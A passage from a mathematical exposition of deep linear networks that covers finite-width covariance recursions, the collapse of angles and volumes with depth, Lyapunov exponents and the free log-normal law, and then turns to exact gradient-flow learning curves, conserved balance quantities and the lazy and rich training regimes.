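To find how $C$ changes, average $\Phi_{ab}\Phi_{cd}$ over the newest weights. This product is a sum over two neurons $i$ and $k$, divided by $n^2$. Wick's theorem again gives three pairings. The one that matches $a$ with $b$ and $c$ with $d$ contributes for all $n^2$ choices of neurons, while the other two contribute only when $i=k$. Therefore

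$$\mathbb E\big[\Phi^{(\ell+1)}_{ab}\Phi^{(\ell+1)}_{cd}\,\big|\,\Phi^{(\ell)}\big]=\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ab}\Phi^{(\ell)}_{cd}+\frac1n\Big(\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ac}\Phi^{(\ell)}_{bd}+\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ad}\Phi^{(\ell)}_{bc}\Big).$$

Averaging over the earlier layers as well and subtracting $K_{ab}K_{cd}$ gives the exact recursion that Nica and Ortmann derive:

$$C^{(\ell+1)}_{ab;cd}=C^{(\ell)}_{ab;cd}+K_{ac}K_{bd}+K_{ad}K_{bc}+\frac1n\Big(C^{(\ell)}_{ac;bd}+C^{(\ell)}_{ad;bc}\Big).$$

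It starts from $C^{(0)}=0$, because the inputs are fixed. The last bracket contains the same quantity with its indices rearranged, so the solution must combine all three pairings of the inputs:

$$C^{(\ell)}_{ab;cd}=v_\ell\,\big(K_{ac}K_{bd}+K_{ad}K_{bc}\big)+w_\ell\,K_{ab}K_{cd}.$$

Substituting this form into the recursion gives

$$v_{\ell+1}=v_\ell+1+\frac{v_\ell+w_\ell}{n},\qquad w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell+\frac{2v_\ell}{n},$$

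with $v_0=w_0=0$. The combinations $2v+w$ and $v-w$ each follow a recursion of their own, and solving those two gives

$$v_\ell=\frac n3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{\ell}-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{\ell}\Big],\qquad w_\ell=\frac n3\Big[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^{\ell}+2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{\ell}-3\Big].$$

When all four inputs are the same, $C$ reduces to $2v_\ell+w_\ell=n[(1+2/n)^\ell-1]$, the single-input result.

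### The pairing that first-order theory misses

To first order in $1/n$, the fourth cumulant contains only the two pairings multiplied by $v$, with $v_\ell=\ell$ and $w_\ell=0$. The third pairing, $K_{ab}K_{cd}$, describes how the sizes of two signals vary together. For two perpendicular inputs of mean square 1, the covariance of $\Phi_{11}$ and $\Phi_{22}$ is exactly $w_\ell/n$.

In layer 1 this covariance is zero, because perpendicular inputs give independent Gaussian signals. But in a finite layer, two independent signals are not exactly perpendicular; they have an overlap of order $1/\sqrt n$. The next matrix therefore tends to stretch or shrink them together. This shared effect is proportional to the squared overlap, so $w$ grows by $2v/n$ per layer. For small $\ell/n$, $w$ is about $\ell(\ell-1)/n$.

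The table gives both coefficients for a network of width 32.

| Layer of the overlap matrix | $v$, exact | $v$, first order | $w$, exact | $w$, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 16 | 21.7 | 16 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 32 | 70.4 | 32 | 49.9 | 0 |

After 32 steps, $w$, which first-order theory sets to zero, is larger than the value that theory gives for $v$. The mean squares for two perpendicular inputs then have a correlation of $w/(2v+w)\approx0.26$ across networks, which approaches one third as the depth increases.

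Nica and Ortmann checked these values in their 65,536 simulated networks of width 32, using two perpendicular inputs. For $v$, they multiplied each neuron's values on the two inputs and measured the covariance of this product between two neurons. For $w$, they compared the square of one neuron's value on the first input with the square of another neuron's value on the second. The third pairing appears in the simulations, and first-order theory again fails at depths comparable to the width.

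A second set of simulations varied the correlation $\rho$ between two inputs of mean square 1, with about four million pairs of neurons for each value. The covariance of the two squares is $(2\rho^2v+w)/n$, compared with $2\rho^2\ell/n$ to first order. At $\rho=0.5$ and eight steps, $n$ times the covariance is 6.4, while the first-order value is 4. At $\rho=0$ the first-order theory predicts no dependence, but the simulations showed a clear positive covariance after eight steps.

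Both tests need two neurons. For a single neuron, the three covariances in the fourth cumulant add up to $(2v+w)/n$ times the sum of all three pairings, so the cumulant depends on $v$ and $w$ only through $2v+w$. A single neuron computes a weighted sum of the input components, and the direction of its effective weight vector is uniformly random. Only the vector's length has an unusual distribution, which can be measured with a single input.

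ReLU networks have no comparable exact solution for several inputs. In these networks, the squares for two initially perpendicular inputs are correlated at first order, because ReLU layers make such inputs positively correlated.

### Constant average overlap, changing angles

The coefficients $v$ and $w$ also describe how the angle between two inputs changes with depth. For two perpendicular inputs of mean square 1, the average overlap is still zero at layer 32 of a network of width 32. But the squared overlap $\Phi_{12}^2$ averages $v/n=2.20$, and the product of the mean squares, $\Phi_{11}\Phi_{22}$, averages $1+w/n=2.56$.

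The difference between the last two quantities is the determinant of the overlap matrix,

$$\det\Phi=\Phi_{11}\Phi_{22}-\Phi_{12}^2=\Phi_{11}\Phi_{22}\sin^2\theta .$$

Apart from a factor of $n^2$, this is the squared area of the parallelogram spanned by the two signals. It averages $2.56-2.20=0.36$. If the signals had stayed perpendicular, it would equal the product of the mean squares.

From the exact solution, the average determinant is $(1-1/n)^\ell$, which explains the second power in the formulas for $v$ and $w$. Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, give the general version. At $C_W=1$, one layer multiplies the average squared volume spanned by $k$ vectors by

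$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{j-1}{n}\Big).$$

This holds for any independent weights with the usual mean and variance, Gaussian or not. So although the average squared length of every signal is constant, the average squared area decreases, and the average squared volume decreases faster for larger $k$.

For Gaussian weights we can find the full distribution of the area. Apply a matrix of standard Gaussian weights to two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The results are two independent Gaussian vectors with $n$ components each. The squared length of the first, the base of the parallelogram, is a chi-squared variable $Q$ with $n$ degrees of freedom. The height is the length of the part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first. This part has only $n-1$ free directions, so its squared length is an independent chi-squared variable $Q'$ with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. A linear map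 multiplies all areas in a plane by the same factor, and hence for any two inputs

$$\det\Phi^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\,\frac{Q}{n}\,\frac{Q'}{n}\,\det\Phi^{(\ell)} .$$

To isolate the angle, take logarithms and subtract those of the two mean squares. Each mean square grows on average by $\ln C_W+\psi(n/2)+\ln(2/n)$ per layer, as found for a single input. After the subtraction, the average change in $\ln\sin^2\theta$ is

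$$\psi\Big(\frac{n-1}2\Big)-\psi\Big(\frac n2\Big)\approx-\frac1n .$$

This rate is exact for any starting angle. The typical squared sine therefore shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ per layer. The weight variance cancels, so adjusting $C_W$ to preserve the typical length does not affect the angle.

The table shows the typical result for two initially perpendicular inputs. Its last column gives the acute angle between the lines on which the two signals lie.

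| Network | Typical $\sin^2\theta$ | Angle between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 100 neurons | 0.90 | 72° |
| 32 layers of 32 neurons | 0.35 | 36° |
| 96 layers of 64 neurons | 0.22 | 28° |
| 100 layers of 10 neurons | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 0.16° |

### The average angle stays constant too

Oddly, the average angle over networks does not reveal this collapse either. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, study how the angle evolves when depth and width grow together. For a linear network, their limiting equation is

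$$d\theta=\sin\theta\,dB_t,\qquad t=\frac{\ell}{n},$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. In a network of large but finite width, each layer changes the angle by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about $\sin\theta/\sqrt n$. At width 100 this is about 6 degrees when the signals are perpendicular, but only 1 degree when they are 10 degrees apart. The steps become smaller near 0 and 180 degrees, so an angle that gets close to either end tends to stay there.

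The average angle between two signals stays exactly constant with depth, at every width. A neuron with Gaussian weights gives two signals opposite signs with probability $\theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them in the previous layer. Averaged over the earlier layers' weights, this probability is the average angle divided by $180°$. The neuron's effective weights on the original inputs also have a uniformly random direction, so the same probability must equal the original angle divided by $180°$. The average angle therefore equals the original angle.

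Suppose two inputs start 60 degrees apart. In a very deep network, their signals end up almost parallel in two thirds of initialisations and almost opposite in the other third, so the average angle is still 60 degrees. At $C_W=1$ their average overlap does not change with depth either. Neither average shows that the signals in almost every network have collapsed onto a single line.

The two signals move onto a common line, but generally at different positions along it, because the distance between them typically changes at the same rate as their lengths. The network loses the information in all the other directions.

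In a ReLU network, by contrast, the correlation between two signals approaches 1 even at infinite width, and the random steps of a finite network speed this up. Li, Nica and Roy show that bringing the activation function closer to the identity as the width $n$ grows slows it down. If the function's slopes on the two sides of zero differ from 1 by order $1/\sqrt n$, the nonlinearity and the random steps have comparable effects. In simulations with width and depth 150, their equation closely matched the full distribution of the correlation. The infinite-width equation was much less accurate because it omits the random steps. If the slopes are closer to 1 than this, the equation reduces to the one for linear networks.

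With more inputs, the loss of volume is severe even in fairly shallow networks. For $m$ inputs, the Gram determinant gains independent chi-squared factors with $n,n-1,\dots,n-m+1$ degrees of freedom at each layer. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues find that when depth and width grow together with $L/n=t$ and $C_W=1$, the change in its logarithm is Gaussian, with mean $-m(m+1)t/2$ and variance $2mt$. For two inputs, the mean is $-3t$ and the variance is $4t$.

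In the running example, with 100 neurons per layer, the overlap matrix of ten initially perpendicular inputs has a typical determinant of about 0.003 at layer 10 (using the exact chi-squared factors). The shortening of the ten signals accounts for a factor of 0.37, and the changes in the angles between them account for the remaining factor of about 0.009, although any one pair is still roughly perpendicular.

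### The full Lyapunov spectrum

The areas and volumes lead to the singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_n$ of the weight product $W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}$. These are the factors by which the network stretches $n$ perpendicular input directions, so it maps a sphere of radius 1 to an ellipsoid whose semi-axes have lengths $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The singular values change exponentially with depth, and their long-run rates $\lambda_k=\lim\frac1L\ln s_k$ are called the Lyapunov exponents.

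As Forrester (2012), in *Lyapunov exponents for products of complex Gaussian random matrices*, explains, the sum of the $k$ largest exponents is the growth rate of the logarithm of a $k$-dimensional volume. In general one has to find the set of vectors whose volume grows fastest. For Gaussian matrices every set behaves alike, so one layer is enough, as it was for a single vector. Adding one vector brings in one more chi-squared factor, whose average logarithm gives the next exponent. For square weight matrices of width $n$, the result is

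$$\lambda_k=\frac12\Big[\ln C_W+\ln\frac2n+\psi\Big(\frac{n-k+1}2\Big)\Big],\qquad k=1,\dots,n.$$

The formula comes from Newman's *The distribution of Lyapunov exponents* (1986). In 2012, Forrester knew of no other exact calculation for matrices of general size, except for diagonal matrices, and added one for matrices with complex Gaussian entries. The first exponent is the growth rate of a single vector's length. The table gives several other exponents for width 100 and $C_W=1$.

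| $k$ | $\lambda_k$ | Long-run factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0050 | 0.995 |
| 2 | −0.0101 | 0.990 |
| 3 | −0.0152 | 0.985 |
| 50 | −0.347 | 0.707 |
| 100 | −2.94 | 0.053 |

Changing $C_W$ adds the same amount to every exponent, so the gaps between them do not depend on the weight variance. The gap between the first two is about $1/(2n)$, so the ratio $s_1/s_2$ grows roughly like $e^{L/(2n)}$ in a sufficiently deep network. As angles collapse, their typical sine shrinks at the same rate.

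The exponents describe the limit of infinite depth. In *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, Hanin and Paouris (2020) determine how deep a finite network must be for the exponents to apply. Once $L$ is much larger than $n\ln n$, the ratio $s_1/s_2$ is at least $e^{cL/n}$ with high probability, where $c$ is a positive constant. They also prove that in somewhat deeper networks the logarithms of the largest singular values are approximately independent Gaussians. Their large-width approximation to the exponents is too large by a factor of two, but their exact formula is correct.

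At width 100, the logarithm of $s_1/s_2$ averages about 5 after 1,000 layers, so the first singular value is typically roughly 160 times the second. The ratio varies greatly between networks because the standard deviation of its logarithm is about $\sqrt{L/n}$, or roughly 3. After 10,000 layers, the logarithm averages about 51 with a standard deviation of about 10, so the first direction dominates in practically every network.

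When $s_1$ is much larger than the other singular values, the weight product is close to a rank-one matrix. For nearly every input, the output is then approximately a multiple of one fixed vector, and that multiple depends only on the input's component along one random direction. The network therefore behaves almost as if it had a one-neuron bottleneck, even though every layer has $n$ neurons and the exact matrix has full rank. The width needed to avoid this grows with the depth.

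In a linear network with 100 layers of 10 neurons, the shape Kogler and colleagues used for their MNIST test, the largest singular value is typically a few hundred times the second largest. Lyapunov initialisation would preserve the typical length of a signal in this network, but the signals of different inputs would still lie almost on one line. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are equal.

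### Most directions shrink in shallow networks too

The smaller exponents affect the network long before it is close to rank one. Each layer multiplies the product of all the singular values by the absolute value of its matrix's determinant, so the geometric mean of the singular values can be calculated exactly at any depth. For ten square layers of width 100 with $C_W=1$, the typical geometric mean is about 0.006. A typical input still keeps about 95 per cent of its length, because it has a component along every direction, and the few directions that the network stretches make up for the many that it shrinks.

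At $C_W=1$, Newman's formula gives $e^{2\lambda_k}\approx(n-k+1)/n$ for $k$ not too close to $n$, and these values are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Hanin and Paouris prove that, for the singular values $s_k$ of the product, the distribution of $s_k^{2/L}$ correspondingly approaches a uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ as width and depth both grow, whatever their ratio. The density of $s_k^{1/L}$ then increases linearly across the same interval, so the result is usually called the triangle law.

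Isopi and Newman (1992), in *The Triangle Law for Lyapunov Exponents of Large Random Matrices*, extended the law beyond Gaussian weights. They took depth to infinity first, then width. Hanin and Jiang prove the law when depth and width grow together, at any relative rate. Their result requires weights with mean zero, the usual variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded probability density.

Random matrix theory doesn't usually require a bounded density, but it is necessary for very deep products. If the weights take only the values $\pm1/\sqrt n$, for example, each layer has a tiny chance of being a rank-one matrix. When the number of layers is exponential in $n^2$, at least one layer is likely to have rank one, which reduces the whole product to rank one.

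Taking the $L$-th root in this law obscures most of the effect of the depth-to-width ratio. After 1,000 layers, two singular values whose $L$-th roots differ by 1 per cent differ by a factor of about 20,000. The spacing of neighbouring singular values depends on the ratio, even for Gaussian weights. Hanin and Jiang list as an open question whether this spacing is the same for other weight distributions. At fixed width, the Lyapunov exponents are known to depend on the weight distribution.

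### Many inputs and the free log-normal law

A different limit keeps the singular values without taking a root. If $m$ inputs form the columns of a matrix, multiplying it by the weight matrices gives a layer's signals as an $n\times m$ matrix. Dividing the squared singular values of this matrix by $n$ gives the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. Each eigenvalue is the mean square of the signal for a particular combination of inputs.

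Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues obtain the distribution of these eigenvalues in two stages. They first let depth and width go to infinity with $L/n$ and $m$ fixed. At $C_W=1$ and with $t=\ell/n$, the eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ then follow

$$d\mu_i=\sqrt2\,\mu_i\,dB_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\mu_i\mu_j}{\mu_i-\mu_j}\,dt,$$

where the $B_i$ are independent Brownian motions. The first term alone would make each eigenvalue log-normal, as for a single input. The sum pushes eigenvalues apart, most strongly when they are close together. Each eigenvalue is pushed by $m-1$ others, so with many inputs the spectrum spreads about $m$ times as fast as the length of a single signal varies.

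In the second stage they therefore let $m$ go to infinity with

$$\tau=\frac{Lm}{n}$$

held fixed. If the inputs are perpendicular with mean square 1, the distribution of the eigenvalues converges to the free log-normal law. The word "free" comes from free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated to one another. To construct the law, take two such symmetric matrices. The eigenvalues of the first follow a semicircular density with mean zero and variance $\tau$, and those of the second are spread evenly between $-\tau$ and 0. The exponentials of the eigenvalues of their sum have the free log-normal distribution.

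Unlike the ordinary log-normal distribution, this law has a smallest and a largest possible value.

| $\tau$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 4.86 |
| 10 | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ | 29.8 |

One simulation used 200 perpendicular inputs in a network with five layers of 10,000 neurons, which gives $\tau=0.1$. The depth-to-width ratio is only 0.0005, so the mean square of each signal varies by about 3 per cent between networks, but the eigenvalues range from about 0.5 to 1.8. So a network can nearly preserve the length of every input and still distort the geometry of a large set of inputs.

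The theorem requires Gaussian weights and linearly independent inputs, so the number of inputs cannot exceed the input dimension. If the inputs differ in size or are not perpendicular, the limit combines the free log-normal law with the starting distribution of eigenvalues. The order of the two stages also matters. At fixed $\tau$, the ratio $L/n=\tau/m$ goes to zero in the second stage, and nobody has yet proved the same result when depth, width and the number of inputs grow together. The simulation suggests that the law is still informative for finite networks.

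Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues also use the law to predict the error of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) when it fits only an output layer on top of fixed random layers. The targets are noisy random combinations of the last layer's signals, and they measure the error on the same inputs used for fitting. The predictions agreed well with simulations at finite size. This test suits the theory because the average error for such targets depends only on the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. For a structured target, the error also depends on how the target aligns with the eigenvectors, which the free log-normal law does not describe.

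## Exact learning curves from aligned starting weights

Averaging layer by layer works only before training, but the equations of training can be solved exactly for certain starting weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found such a solution for linear networks of any depth. The solution gives the learning time as a function of depth and starting scale.

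### The assumptions

The loss is half the average squared distance between the outputs and the targets. The learning rate is small enough that the weights follow a smooth path, called gradient flow. Time $t$ along this path is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time takes 100 steps.

The inputs are whitened, which means that different components are uncorrelated over the training data and each has mean square 1. Training then depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $yx^T$ over inputs $x$ and targets $y$. If $W=W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}$ is the network's overall matrix, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of $\Sigma-W$, plus a constant, and each layer follows

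$$\frac{dW^{(\ell)}}{dt}=\big(W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(\ell+1)}\big)^T\,(\Sigma-W)\,\big(W^{(\ell-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big)^T .$$

The singular value decomposition splits the correlation matrix into modes, $\Sigma=\sum_k s_k\,p_kq_k^T$. Each mode links an input direction $q_k$ to an output direction $p_k$ with strength $s_k$. In data on living things, for example, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

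The starting weights are aligned with these modes. The first layer sends each $q_k$ to its own direction in the first hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes. Later layers also keep the modes perpendicular, and the last layer sends mode $k$ to $p_k$. Gradient flow preserves this arrangement, so the modes never mix. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* shows that even if neighbouring layers start aligned with each other, gradient flow generally destroys that alignment when the network's outermost directions do not match the data.

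Finally, every layer multiplies a given mode by the same strength $a$, so the whole network multiplies it by $u=a^L$.

### The equation for one mode

Suppose for a moment that the layers have different strengths $a_1,\dots,a_L$. The mode's share of the loss is $\tfrac12(s-a_1a_2\cdots a_L)^2$, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da_\ell}{dt}=\Big(\prod_{k\neq\ell}a_k\Big)(s-u).$$

Strengths that start equal stay equal, so $da/dt=a^{L-1}(s-u)$. Since $u=a^L$, the chain rule gives $du/dt=La^{L-1}\,da/dt$, and therefore

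$$\frac{du}{dt}=L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

The factor $s-u$ is the remaining error. The factor $L\,u^{2-2/L}$ arises because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the strengths of all the other layers, so when every layer is weak, every gradient is tiny even if the error is large. For $L=1$ this factor is 1, so the error decays exponentially from the start, at the same rate for every mode.

For two layers the equation becomes $du/dt=2u(s-u)$, the logistic equation. Separating the variables and integrating from $u_0$ to $u$ gives

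$$t=\frac1{2s}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)},\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st}-1+s/u_0}.$$

While $u$ is small, it grows like $e^{2st}$, but growth from 0.001 to 0.01 hardly changes the error, so the loss curve looks flat at first. With $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the mode reaches 10 per cent of its target after 2.4 units of time and 90 per cent after another 2.2. Starting from $10^{-6}$ extends the plateau to 5.8 units, but the rise from 10 to 90 per cent still takes 2.2.

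Stronger modes rise earlier. A second mode with $s=2$ and the same starting value of 0.001 is half learned at $t=1.9$, when the mode with $s=1$ has reached 4 per cent of its target. With several well-separated modes, the loss falls in steps.

Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with simulations of two-layer networks that learned 1,000 features for each of 32 input patterns. The curves reasonably approximated learning in linear networks with small random starting weights, even though those weights are not aligned. Networks with tanh activations behaved similarly on this task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

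### How long the plateau lasts

For any depth, the time to reach a strength $u_f$ is

$$t=\int_{u_0}^{u_f}\frac{du}{L\,u^{2-2/L}(s-u)} .$$

When $u_0$ is small, most of this time passes while $u$ is still far below $s$. Replacing $s-u$ by $s$ gives the approximate waiting time

$$t_{\text{wait}}\approx\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}\quad(L=2),\qquad t_{\text{wait}}\approx\frac{u_0^{-(1-2/L)}}{(L-2)\,s}\quad(L\ge3).$$

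The table compares it with exact times for $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$.

| $L$ | Approximate wait | Time to 10 per cent | Time to 50 per cent | From 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 1.8 |

Greater depth lengthens the plateau and slightly shortens the rise. Making $u_0$ a thousand times smaller adds only 3.5 time units to the plateau at $L=2$, but makes it 10 times longer at $L=3$ and about 32 times longer at $L=4$.

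These networks all start with the same overall strength. If instead every layer starts with the same strength $a<1$, then $u_0=a^L$ and the wait becomes

$$t_{\text{wait}}\approx\frac{a^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,s},$$

which grows exponentially with depth. With $a=0.1$ and $s=1$, it is 10 units for three layers, 50 for four, 333 for five and about 12 million for ten.

A weight variance below 1 slows learning, because the signal shrinks exponentially with depth and this makes the gradients small. In an aligned network, the counterpart of $C_W=0.5$ is $a=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. With 50 layers, this value gives an initial plateau of about 350,000 units of time, whereas $a=1$ gives none. Saxe concludes in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* that deep networks with small random starting weights need exponentially more iterations than shallow ones.

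Starting above 1 causes a different problem, which doesn't arise under gradient flow because its steps are infinitely small. The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss. For 50 layers and $s=1$, the curvature is 50 at the solution but about 1.1 million at a start of $a=1.1$, so the initial learning rate must be more than 20,000 times smaller than the largest one that is stable at the solution. Both parts of Roberts and Yaida's heuristic argument for $C_W=1$ therefore have exact counterparts in aligned networks.

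Comparisons between depths also have to account for curvature. At the solution it is $L\,s^{2-2/L}$, so the learning rate has to fall roughly like $1/L$. With $s=1$, a learning rate of $1/L$ and a fixed small $u_0$, the number of steps on the initial plateau approaches $1/u_0$ as depth increases, so very deep networks are slower than shallow ones by only a finite amount.

Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST with aligned networks of 2 to 99 weight matrices. They started every network at $u_0=0.001$ and tried 20 learning rates at each depth. The learning time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell as predicted. This is consistent with the exponential wait, because holding $u_0$ at 0.001 requires stronger layers in deeper networks. The strength per layer is 0.03 with two matrices and 0.93 with 99.

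Pretraining can produce strong, aligned starting weights without first calculating the modes. If a linear network first learns to reproduce its inputs, its weights align with the inputs' principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and its overall strengths approach 1. This helps with the later task only if those components match the task's input directions $q_k$. Saxe and colleagues found an approximate match for MNIST, and a pretrained five-layer network learned faster than one with small random weights, even counting pretraining time.

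### When modes finish one at a time

A stronger mode starts rising earlier, but the next mode may start before the stronger one has finished. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, calculate how small the starting value $u_0$ must be for two modes to have separate learning phases. They prove that the largest suitable $u_0$ depends exponentially on the ratio of the two modes' targets when $L=2$, but only polynomially in deeper networks.

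For a concrete case, require the stronger mode to reach 90 per cent of its target before the weaker one reaches 10 per cent. The mode equation then gives these upper limits on a common starting strength:

| Targets | Largest $u_0$ for $L=2$ | Largest $u_0$ for $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.0007 | 0.024 |
| 1.2 and 1 | $10^{-11}$ | 0.002 |

The difference comes from early growth, when a small mode grows at the relative rate $L\,s\,u^{1-2/L}$. For two layers this rate is $2s$ regardless of $u$, so two modes with similar targets separate slowly. For more layers the rate increases with $u$, so the mode that is ahead grows at a higher relative rate and the two separate faster.

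The mode with the larger target is guaranteed to be learned first only if both modes also start equally strong, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* points out. In a two-layer network, a mode with target 2 that starts at $10^{-6}$ is half learned at $t=3.6$, while a mode with target 1 that starts at 0.01 is half learned at $t=2.3$.

### What gradient flow conserves

Equal strength in every layer is a special case of a more general rule. For two neighbouring layers, the flow equation can be written with a common matrix $M$, which contains the error and the weights of all the other layers:

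$$\frac{dW^{(\ell)}}{dt}=W^{(\ell+1)T}M,\qquad \frac{dW^{(\ell+1)}}{dt}=M\,W^{(\ell)T}.$$

Multiply the first equation on the right by $W^{(\ell)T}$ and the second on the left by $W^{(\ell+1)T}$. The right-hand sides are now identical. Adding the transposes shows that $W^{(\ell)}W^{(\ell)T}$ and $W^{(\ell+1)T}W^{(\ell+1)}$ change at the same rate, so

$$W^{(\ell+1)T}W^{(\ell+1)}-W^{(\ell)}W^{(\ell)T}=\text{constant}.$$

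The argument does not assume whitened inputs or aligned weights. Weights are balanced if this difference is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. An imbalance in the starting weights lasts throughout training, even after the network has fitted the data perfectly.

For one mode in two layers with strengths $a$ and $b$, the conserved quantity is $c=b^2-a^2$. The mode moves along a hyperbola until it reaches the curve $ab=s$, and where it lands depends on $c$. So does its speed. Differentiating $u=ab$ gives $du/dt=(a^2+b^2)(s-u)$, and because $(a^2+b^2)^2=(b^2-a^2)^2+4a^2b^2$,

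$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

When $c=0$ this is the logistic equation. When $|c|$ is much larger than $u$ and $s$, the square root is nearly constant, so the error decays exponentially at rate $|c|$, with no plateau even if $u_0$ is tiny.

Learning can also fail when the conserved difference $c$ is zero. If $s$ is positive and the two layers start with weights of equal size and opposite sign, gradient flow takes both weights to the saddle at zero, where they stay. If $c$ is nonzero, the path misses the saddle. Weights can get stuck this way when a network has to reverse something it has learned. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, found that the exact solution stays at the saddle, whereas numerical simulations escape after a long delay because of rounding errors.

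### Lazy and rich learning

In the lazy regime of training, the weights change little relative to their size and the tangent kernel stays nearly fixed, as it does in very wide networks with the weight scaling used here. In the rich regime, the kernel and the hidden representations change substantially to fit the task.

For a single mode in two layers, the kernel is just the number $a^2+b^2$. The table shows three starts for a target of 1.

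| Starting weights | Starting product | Final weights | Kernel, start to end | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.02 to 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 and 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.06 and 0.49 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 0.17 |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 1 and 1 | 18 to 2 | 0.05 |

The networks in the first two rows compute the same function at the start and at the end. The first learns in the rich regime, and its kernel grows by a factor of 100, while the second is close to the lazy regime. Nearly all the change in the second network is in the weaker layer, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of the other. Saxe proves that, in general, weaker layers change more.

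The third row shows that a network can learn quickly without being in the lazy regime. Braun and colleagues showed this by training networks to link living things to their features. Networks with small random weights learned slowly and in steps, and their hidden layers came to reflect the similarities between the items. Networks with large random weights learned quickly but did not develop this structure, while those with large balanced weights learned just as quickly and did develop it. The shape of the learning curve is therefore not enough to tell which regime a network is in.

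*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the two-layer equations when the conserved matrix is $cI$, a multiple of the identity. As $c$ moves away from zero in either direction, the learning curves of aligned modes change from sigmoidal to exponential, as in the one-mode formula. If the input, hidden and output widths are equal, large positive and large negative values of $c$ both lead to lazy learning.

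When the layer widths are unequal, the course of learning depends on which layer is stronger. Suppose the hidden layer is as wide as the output but narrower than the input. A strong second layer can stay almost fixed while the weak first layer learns the task. A strong first layer, however, passes on only some of the input directions, probably not the ones the task needs. The second layer first fits as much of the task as it can from those directions, and then the first layer has to rotate toward the ones the task needs. Dominé and colleagues call this delayed rich learning.

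Unbalanced solutions are also more sensitive to errors in the weights. In the one-mode case, small independent noise in both weights adds an error proportional to $a^2+b^2$. At the solution, this sum equals $\sqrt{c^2+4s^2}$, which is smallest when $c=0$. Dominé and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole weight matrices when the input and output widths are equal.

### Solutions without alignment

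These later solutions don't require the starting weights to match the data. They build on Kenji Fukumizu's 1998 work, which *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits as the first exact solution for balanced starts. Fukumizu tracked a matrix containing the network's overall map and the products $W^{(1)T}W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}W^{(2)T}$, rather than each weight. For whitened inputs and balanced weights, this matrix obeys a Riccati equation, a matrix version of the logistic equation with a known solution.

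Braun and colleagues extend the solution to unequal input and output widths and rewrite it in a form that is numerically stable. One special case shows what happens to unaligned weights. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the targets $s_k$, and let $A(t)$ be the network's overall matrix expressed in the modes of the data. If the weights are balanced and $A(0)$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, then

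$$A(t)^{-1}=e^{-Dt}A(0)^{-1}e^{-Dt}+\big(I-e^{-2Dt}\big)D^{-1}.$$

For a single mode this is the logistic solution. With several modes, the off-diagonal entries of $A$ measure how strongly an input direction drives the wrong output direction. For example, when the targets are 2 and 1 and the diagonal entries start at 0.001, an off-diagonal entry that starts at 0.0005 grows to a peak of about 0.08 near $t=2.1$ and then vanishes. Making all the starting entries 100 times smaller lowers the peak to about 0.027. Cross-coupling therefore stays small relative to the targets when the starting entries are small, which explains why the aligned formulas work well in simulations from small random weights.

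The Riccati solutions apply only to two-layer networks and still require whitened inputs. Braun and colleagues' version also requires exactly balanced weights and a starting matrix of full rank. Dominé and colleagues relax the balance condition to $cI$ and drop the rank condition, but require the hidden layer to be exactly as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

### What an independent Gaussian draw violates

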